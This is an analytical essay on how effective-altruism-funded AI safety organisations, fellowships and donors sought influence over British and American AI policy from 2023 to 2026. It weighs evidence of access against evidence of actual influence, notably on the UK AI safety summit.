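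Many of these people had known each other for years. Anderljung, Whittlestone, CLTR's two founders and Jade Leung, who later joined the government's AI taskforce, had all worked on a report with the philosopher Toby Ord, according to CSER's profile of Angus Mercer. The report, *Future Proof*, came out in June 2021, well before ChatGPT made ministers interested in the subject.

The government also wanted outside help. At an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023, Matt Clifford, later one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, encouraged people who cared about AI safety to join the government or seek a secondment. He said there was a "huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides" and warned that exaggerating apocalyptic risks did not usually work with policymakers. A government spokesperson told Politico that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement".

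CLTR kept its access to government after the summit. Between March and May 2024 it wrote a brief for the technology department on how AI developers should manage risk, sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft risk assessments and joined a round table with Michelle Donelan, according to CLTR's *Our Work*. It also briefed the Labour Party, which won the general election that July.

### Who paid the organisations

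Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund stand out among the funders. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Politico reported the figures below for CAIS and the Alignment Research Center, which ran ARC Evals until December 2023. The CLTR figures come from Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) and a page about CLTR on the Effective Altruism Forum.

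| Organisation | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | Open Philanthropy | $5.2 million |
| Alignment Research Center | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.25 million |
| | Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million |
| | FTX Foundation | $1.25 million, which the centre promised to return |
| CLTR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $2.8 million by June 2022 |
| | A private foundation | More than £1 million |
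| | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, awarded in August 2024 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy and others | $4.2 million drawn on in 2023 |

The FTX Foundation belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Open Philanthropy's grant to CLTR came after the events of 2023, so it did not pay for CLTR's work on the summit. According to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), FLI also received some of its money from Open Philanthropy.

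GovAI is open about how much it depends on Open Philanthropy, which had been its largest funder and in 2024 was about to cover most of its expenses for the next two years. GovAI planned to hire a fundraiser and find more supporters, mainly to become more resilient.

The same donors had ties to the AI companies. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind and had been one of its directors. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

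Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work. These answers largely address the suspicion of personal enrichment, but a foundation that expects to receive the profits still has a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

### The Horizon fellowships in Washington

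In the United States, donors could pay for people to work inside Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists it places as fellows in government offices and think tanks, while the host office directs their work. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows, and by October 2023 it was funding more than a dozen.

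Current and former fellows worked in several places that mattered for AI policy:

- **Senators' offices:** Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had an AI fellow, and Todd Young had one working on biosecurity. These were the three senators who ran the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer. Richard Blumenthal's AI fellow had come directly from OpenAI.
- **Congressional committees:** the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.
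- **Federal departments:** Defense, Homeland Security and State.
- **Think tanks:** RAND, Georgetown University's CSET and others.

The arrangement was legal. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Older programmes, such as those of TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also place outside specialists in Congress.

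Critics argued the arrangement was still improper. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants a particular policy, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their links to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies.

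Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But Open Philanthropy had stated, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the programme was open to people who shared its funder's interest in catastrophic risks. It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. So the programme probably favoured people who already cared about these risks, without requiring them to agree on what to do.

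The fellows' work is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy had said they would help with "drafting legislation" and educate members of Congress. Photographs show at least two fellows at the first AI Insight Forum, which was closed. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked mostly on a law about computer chips and science. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with his licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.

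Open Philanthropy also paid for advice from outside Congress, giving RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. On 19 April, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Alstott's later advice resembles parts of Biden's executive order. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and said that the proposal was not yet final and that the grants had not affected RAND's recommendations.

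This email is better evidence of an attempt to change policy than anything Politico found about the fellows, because it contained a specific proposal and named its audience. It also shows that some staffers were reading about licensing a month before Sam Altman recommended it to the Senate.

Technology companies used the same method. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay the salaries of six AI staffers through AAAS. Congress had too few people who understood AI, and anyone willing to pay for more could help to fill the gap. Zwetsloot hoped that Congress would eventually employ enough experts of its own to make such programmes unnecessary.

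### New think tanks and registered lobbyists

Several new AI policy groups appeared in Washington in the second half of 2023. Matsakis connected most of them to effective altruism, although their funding varied:

- **The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy**, which later examined Anthropic's safety policy, got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for work on AI governance.
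- **Americans for Responsible Innovation** relied entirely on its co-founder, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute** began with anonymous donors from technology and finance. It had already met two dozen lawmakers, and its polls had appeared in Axios and Vox.

Funding is the least transparent of these. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, which is partly why reporters could easily trace its influence. But nobody outside the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute could check whether its first donors would gain from its proposals.

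CAIS registered its first federal lobbyist that autumn. American law requires lobbyists to register and disclose their spending, which makes formal lobbying easier to track than fellowships or briefings. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had been lobbying on a much larger scale, together spending nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. GovAI's total spending in 2023, most of it on research and staff, was less than 6% of that.

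In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, which specialise in AI, together spent $6 million on lobbying, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to disclosures cited in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Google and Meta also lobby on other issues, including privacy and competition law, so only part of their spending concerned AI.

Lobbying totals also leave out grants, research and fellowships, through which the safety groups' donors did most of their work. Over many years to October 2023, Open Philanthropy spent more than $330 million on reducing the risks of advanced AI, including technical research that had nothing to do with persuading Congress. That was nearly five times what the five companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022, but neither total shows which side had more influence.

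### The charge of conflict of interest

The critics in Politico's British investigation made several different complaints, and an answer to one does not necessarily answer the others.

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to secondments. He saw a push to move people directly from organisations like his into policymaking jobs, and had told such organisations of his reservations. He argued that their close ties to the AI companies meant "we can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars". His criticism carries some weight because he worked in the same field and had nothing obvious to gain from it.

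GovAI is an example of what worried him. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, had become head of long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind but still chaired GovAI's advisory board. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles required "careful attention to conflicts of interest". One of its senior staff left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and its research manager later moved there too. A researcher who might want a job at a lab has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody at the lab asks for a favour.

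Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, made the more serious accusation that the "strong intermingling" of effective altruists and AI companies had made this part of the movement "very subservient" to the companies. He called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Miotti wanted much stricter limits, including the global cap on compute he proposed that autumn. Conjecture also had an interest in the matter because it was competing with the larger labs for talent and attention.

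Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, called the focus on extinction a "dangerous distraction" from the harm AI was already doing. She also argued that talking about "frontier" models made large companies seem indispensable, because only they were building such models. She wanted the government to listen more to civil society and to communities affected by AI. In Washington, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint, adding that the groups worried about present harms had less money and were less organised.

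In reply, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, pointed out that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current labs existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. He denied that financial interests motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. He also disputed the argument that licences protect large companies, saying that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those companies but not on smaller ones.

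CLTR's spokesperson called it independent and non-partisan, and said it worked on both near-term and long-term risks, which its August briefing supports. Whittlestone said she shared the concern about AI companies dominating the debate and had been asking for more independent experts at the summit. A TIME profile also describes her as wary of the conflicts of interest that come from working in industry. These points are a good answer to the charge of serving the companies, but they do not address Kemp's objection that people with a strong view of the problem were helping to run the government's response.

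The British government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy, saying it had consulted widely on its white paper and received diverse views. Most of that consultation took place before the government began to focus on frontier AI, so it is weak evidence of who influenced the change.

Miotti's accusation fits some of the evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing, as did several of the policy groups, and critics expected it to help OpenAI. But the companies disagreed. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the lab with the closest personal ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that Altman was lobbying against a safety measure within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was essential. The measure was probably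 SB 1047, the California bill that CAIS's advocacy arm co-sponsored. CAIS's support for a bill that OpenAI opposed makes it unlikely that the safety groups were simply working for the labs.

The economist Robin Hanson said in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many effective altruists were not eager to make the AI industry less concentrated because they thought the world would be safer with fewer developers and closer supervision. If so, they might sincerely recommend rules that helped the largest companies, and disclosing their finances would not reveal the problem. It would be better to publish the proposals and ask people who do not share these assumptions to criticise them.

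A House of Lords committee made a similar recommendation in *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (February 2024). It called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and warned that officials with little technical knowledge might come to rely on a narrow group of experts. It wanted the technology department to invite systematic challenges to its policies, measure their effect on competition and train its own staff better.

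The committee also examined Ian Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies, including Conjecture, before chairing the government's taskforce. He had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee found "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it thought the public had too little information about the safeguards, and wanted the government to confirm, within six months of any such appointment, that the safeguards were in place.

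In its reply that May, the government said everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, Computer Weekly reported. A declaration lets the department manage a conflict but does not give the public the information the committee had asked for.

### What access can prove

Politico showed convincingly that these organisations had access to officials. Showing that officials acted because of that access is much harder. Good evidence would include an adviser's wording in a government text, an official's account of changing course after a briefing, or a decision that nobody else had recommended.

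The Downing Street presentation illustrates the difficulty. In September the government renamed its taskforce after frontier AI and narrowed the summit to the same subject, and Politico suggested that the paper's ideas were resonating. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July, so officials were also hearing the term "frontier" from companies. The government did not adopt licensing, the paper's most controversial idea, so CLTR may have influenced how officials described the problem without persuading them to accept that solution.

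Blumenthal employed a Horizon fellow when he and Josh Hawley published their licensing plan, but he had also personally heard Altman recommend a licensing agency. Unless someone in the office describes what the fellow did, the placement shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to influence the plan.

The results in the Senate suggest that the fellows had limited influence, and had not "taken over Washington" as Politico's headline put it. Three of the four senators who wrote the May 2024 roadmap had hosted Horizon fellows, yet the roadmap did not propose licensing. The fellows might have affected smaller details, or kept catastrophic risk on the agenda when it would otherwise have been dropped.

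Haydn Belfield is a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist. Groups like his had been petitioning the British government for years about AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. He was not sure they had become any better at it, and explained the new interest differently: "I just think the world's gotten worse." But the years of petitioning meant that officials knew whom to call when they became worried.

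### The dispute from 2024 to 2026

Industry soon organised against the safety groups. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico report, described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's efforts successful because no bill to regulate AI was making progress.

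In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that effective altruism had drawn attention and money away from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) gave the example of Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's fellowship placed with Heinrich in 2022. Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues took this to demonstrate "direct institutional influence channels".

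The example shows that a channel for influence existed, but Loi and colleagues do not identify any advice that Katz gave or any decision that changed as a result. Schumer also had an obvious reason, unrelated to the fellowship, to choose Heinrich, who had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. He relied on work by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She estimated that a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, had given more than $1 billion to the cause (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

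Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The poll is weak evidence because China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect opinions of AI, and a comparison between countries does not show whether American opinion changed after the donors began spending.

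Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers the donors described. If the campaign had created public distrust, one would expect more people to worry about those dangers. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

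Loi and colleagues thought the focus on distant risks suited Silicon Valley and its political allies, especially in the Trump administration. Two months later, a senior member of that administration attacked the same movement as an enemy of the industry. Both accounts can be partly right, because the movement's donors funded groups with different aims, but neither supports the idea of one network serving one interest.

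Companies were still paying to inform congressional staff in 2026. In June, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry non-profit had flown a dozen aides to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. These companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides worked for lawmakers who would help to write the federal bill. A short trip is a smaller favour than a year's salary, but this one let the companies argue directly for the law they wanted.

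Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following August it raised a pledge to $1 billion, "banking on an AI windfall", according to a Chronicle of Philanthropy headline listed by Founders Pledge. If that windfall comes from shares in AI companies, the financial tie that Politico described in 2023 matters much more now. Grantees would be arguing against their funder's financial interest if they recommended strict rules for those companies, and would have more need to justify recommending lenient ones.

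## Whether the statements or the organisations moved governments

At the end of March 2023 the British government treated human extinction from AI as an unlikely event that officials should monitor. Ten weeks later it announced an international summit on AI safety. Many of the steps in between have exact dates, so Britain is the best case for testing what moved a government that year.

At least five explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about when ministers changed course, what words they used and whom they met.

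| Explanation | Timing | Wording | People in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Ministers change course soon after 29 March or 30 May | Phrases from the statements | Signatories |
| Policy organisations | The change follows a paper, briefing or secondment | Technical terms and detailed measures from their papers | Their staff |
| Company leaders | The change follows meetings with them | The companies' own terms, and measures they can accept | Chief executives |
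| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Several governments change in the same months, whoever lobbies them | General concern about chatbots | Nobody in particular |
| Press coverage | Ministers respond within days of the headlines | Phrases from the headlines | Journalists asking questions |

These explanations overlap. The heads of three leading labs signed the extinction statement, company employees co-wrote several of the organisations' papers, and most politicians probably learned of both statements from the press.

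### The British timeline

The UK government's white paper of 29 March proposed a central team to monitor AI risks that might fall between existing regulators' remits, including "high impact but low probability" risks such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. According to the Politico investigation of that September, republished by Revisionist SLC, the white paper offered nothing else on the subject. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy for GovAI, recounts that the government also thought it "premature" to regulate the models behind products like ChatGPT.

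The press first reported the pause letter on the day the white paper came out, so the letter almost certainly did not affect the text, though years of petitioning may have. In a response from CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, a researcher called the passage "encouraging" and looked forward to advising the government on it.

On 18 May Rishi Sunak promised "guardrails" for AI. LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) mentions disinformation and threats to jobs. Six days later Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The only participants it names are Sunak, his technology secretary and the three company heads.

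The government's new tone was public before CAIS published the extinction statement on 30 May. On 27 May Punching Up (2023), a University of Sheffield site, reported that Sunak's government had acknowledged "existential" threats and that the white paper was already said to be out of date.

The extinction statement may have come early enough to change Sunak's mind. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting on 24 May, who said Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asking why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

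That describes the extinction statement, which was still unpublished. Either the sources mixed up two conversations or Sunak had seen an early copy. He could have seen one, because CAIS had to collect and confirm the signatures before publication. If he did, the statement may have influenced him before it was public.

The sources also told TIME that Sunak invited the three men to a summit planned for November. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads argued that Britain could lead such a summit. Both accounts could be true, and either would mean that people in Downing Street were discussing the idea before 30 May. GovAI had an interest in crediting policy organisations, which makes its researchers more believable when they credit the companies. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI.

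Sunak shared the extinction statement online the day it appeared, adding that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters he wanted to reassure people who were worried by the reports, and cited his meeting with the company heads the week before.

Sunak's policy did not change that day. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". In a note that week, the law firm Ropes & Gray reported that Sunak was apparently leaning towards revising the white paper's proposals, and cited a Guardian report that he was encouraging allies to develop an international agreement.

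On 7 June the UK government announced the summit, citing the experts' warning from eight days earlier. That was very little time to conceive a summit of world leaders and prepare the announcement for the prime minister's visit to Washington. The warning more likely affected how the government presented the summit, and perhaps when it announced it, than the decision to hold one. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled policymakers being "in a state of panic" at the time, which would have made the announcement easier to justify.

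The policy organisations' best-documented work in Britain came later. The licensing paper that CLTR presented in Downing Street appeared in July. In August Janjeva and colleagues observed that the government "has shown increasing ambition to take a globally leading role" on AI risks, so they were advising ministers who had already begun to act. The organisations may have held unreported private briefings earlier.

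### Three phrases in government documents

Shared wording can reveal influence, provided that the organisation used the words first and officials were unlikely to have found them elsewhere.

| Phrase or idea | Outside government | Inside government |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier AI" | Licensing paper, 6 July; Frontier Model Forum, late July | "Frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs", 7 June; Frontier AI Taskforce, September |
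| Pausing at thresholds set in advance | Evaluation paper, May; Anthropic's policy, 19 September; ARC Evals' post, 26 September | Guide to company safety policies, 27 October |
| Comparison with pandemics and nuclear war | Extinction statement, 30 May | Summit announcement, 7 June; Sunak's speeches in June and October |

The government's use of "frontier AI" is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The government used the term a month before GovAI, CLTR and their co-authors published the licensing paper, so officials cannot have learned it from the published version. They might have seen a draft or heard the term from the companies, some of whose staff were co-writing the paper. The term could also have come from ordinary English, since the white paper mentions "frontier researchers" and the joint statement of 24 May refers to "the next technological frontier".

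The government's definition (quoted in Ditchley 2024) also differs from the licensing paper's, because it leaves out the condition that a model could be dangerous. Officials copying the paper would probably have kept that condition, since it was the main reason for singling these models out. When the government announced the venue, it was already using "frontier AI" as an ordinary term for the summit's subject (Bletchley Park, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November*).

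The match on thresholds is much closer, since the October guide has a counterpart to each of ARC Evals' five components. With a procedure this detailed, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is less clear who brought the idea to government. Anthropic already had such a policy, company employees had helped to write the May paper on evaluations, and CLTR had an employee seconded to the department. But Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework, so the idea probably came from a policy organisation, even if a company brought it to government.

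Sunak took the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war directly from the extinction statement. At London Tech Week in June, he spoke of risks that some people would put "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war" (The Independent, *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). On 26 October he read out the whole statement in a speech (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

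In that speech, Sunak acknowledged that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen, but he believed leaders had to take the danger seriously once many of the largest AI developers were warning of it themselves. The statement's authority therefore came partly from the three company heads who had signed it. FLI's letter had more signatures, but not theirs. Sunak nevertheless said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and instead announced an institute to test models.

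### New technology, company leaders and the press

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. If these products were the main cause of the policy changes, other governments should have changed their policies in the same months, and some did. The European Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI to its draft AI Act in June.

On 23 May, a week before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its statement, the White House published a plan for AI research that called for work on "existential risk". CAIS described the plan alongside the reactions to its statement, and noted that the White House press secretary had laughed at the notion of extinction from AI a few months earlier.

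The technology alone does not explain why ministers talked about extinction as well as jobs and fraud. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the British government published its white paper. The pause letter led some politicians to connect the chatbot with human extinction. Some members of the European Parliament cited the letter when they asked for a summit, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins referred to it in a Commons debate. He argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems were safe, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

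Company leaders' access to Sunak is the explanation that best fits the dates in Britain. Three of them met him on 24 May, and the government's first prominent reference to existential threats came out of that meeting. But if TIME's sources are right that Sunak raised the risks himself, he was already worried before they met.

The companies' influence over the details is easier to see. In June Sunak announced that the labs would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the parameters that would have let them run and inspect the models on their own computers. The labs refused, and they had more leverage than the officials, who needed their cooperation. TIME reported that officials soon found they could do their tests through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

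Sunak's recollections would help, but they would need checking against documents from the time. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that he now has advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft.

Sympathetic advisers inside government probably helped too. Matt Clifford, who was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME. Ian Hogarth, who took charge of it in June, had signed the pause letter.

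Press coverage best explains the speed of Sunak's response on 30 May. In April Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". Politico argued, in the investigation that Revisionist SLC republished, that this article and the two statements fuelled a "frenzied media cycle" that prompted the prime minister to respond. This plausibly explains the response, but coverage of the extinction statement cannot explain what he had discussed six days earlier. Press coverage is also not really a separate explanation from the statements, because CAIS wrote its statement to attract attention and needed newspapers to get it.

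### Belfield's explanation and the years after 2023

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whom Politico interviewed, thought that the world had changed more than the lobbying had. The timeline fits his view, since much the same people had made much the same arguments for years with little result, and ministers became receptive within months of ChatGPT's release. Belfield had some reason to play down the movement's influence, because he belonged to it and Politico was investigating it, but the later history supports him.

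Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge resembled what GovAI and CLTR had been recommending, and CLTR had briefed the party that spring. However, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, had already called for binding requirements just after the Bletchley summit. Labour won the election but had not introduced a bill a year later. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the United States.

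By March 2026 the UK government's stated priority had moved from AI safety to "sovereignty", broadly a country's ability to control the AI it depends on, according to *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026). The AI minister thought the national testing body needed no extra legal powers. Meanwhile, CLTR had received a £4 million grant, and the organisations had gained three more years of experience with officials. If their efforts were the main influence on how much ministers cared about catastrophic risk, that concern should have grown.

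Later in 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. MPs questioned the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. As in May 2023, a public warning drew a quick response from the prime minister, but a response is much less than a change in the law.

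Belfield's explanation covers when governments paid attention, but not what they did next. A more frightening world would not by itself have given ministers the idea of testing models before release or setting capability thresholds. They needed somebody to supply those ideas, and the organisations had them ready.

### Academic studies of influence

Scholars have studied the public debate about AI more than particular government decisions. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined the Swedish debate before and after ChatGPT, looking at who had written opinion articles in leading newspapers since the early 2010s and what they argued. Its preliminary finding was that academics, rather than politicians, were leading the debate.

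This fits the British pattern, in which scientists and executives gave the warnings and ministers responded. But opinion articles show only who spoke in public, and a politician who wrote none may still have been working on the issue in private. *Setting the AI Agenda* also cites earlier research that found politicians and the media influenced each other. If that was true in Britain, Sunak's meeting with the company heads may have produced some of the coverage he later responded to.

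*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a paper by philosophers, examines whether each premise of the claim that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms is true. One premise is that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. The paper responds that executives are prominent, as their signatures on the extinction statement show, but are not the only voices. It adds that companies in any profitable industry commonly behave this way.

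The answer is only partly convincing. Companies would certainly have lobbied without talk of extinction, but they might have had less success. Sunak cited the developers' own warnings as a reason to act, which suggests that the warnings made the executives more useful to him. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure who gained access to ministers.

The AI Now Institute takes the opposite view, arguing that existential risk "took center stage" in 2023 and often eclipsed the harm companies were already causing. It cites Politico's British investigation, so its argument is not independent evidence about Britain. The argument also shares the weaknesses of that investigation, which gave stronger evidence of access to government than of influence over it.

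### The records that would decide the matter

A few internal documents could settle much of this:

- **The minutes and briefing notes for 24 May** would show whether Sunak had seen the extinction statement, who raised existential risk and who suggested a summit.
- **The first advice to ministers about hosting a summit** would be informative for its date alone. If officials wrote it before 24 May, neither the meeting nor the published statement gave them the idea.
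- **Drafts of the October guide, with comments,** would show whether ARC Evals, CLTR's secondee, a company or an official introduced the thresholds and the preparations to pause.
- **Messages between Downing Street and the signatories, companies and policy organisations** would reveal any briefings before the summit announcement.

An early draft containing an organisation's wording would be stronger evidence of influence than a diary entry for a meeting. A submission listing several options would be stronger still, because it would show which alternatives ministers had and why they rejected them. Even so, Sunak may have formed his view in a conversation that nobody recorded. British departments normally transfer the records they preserve to the National Archives within twenty years, so historians may have to wait until 2043 for many of these papers.
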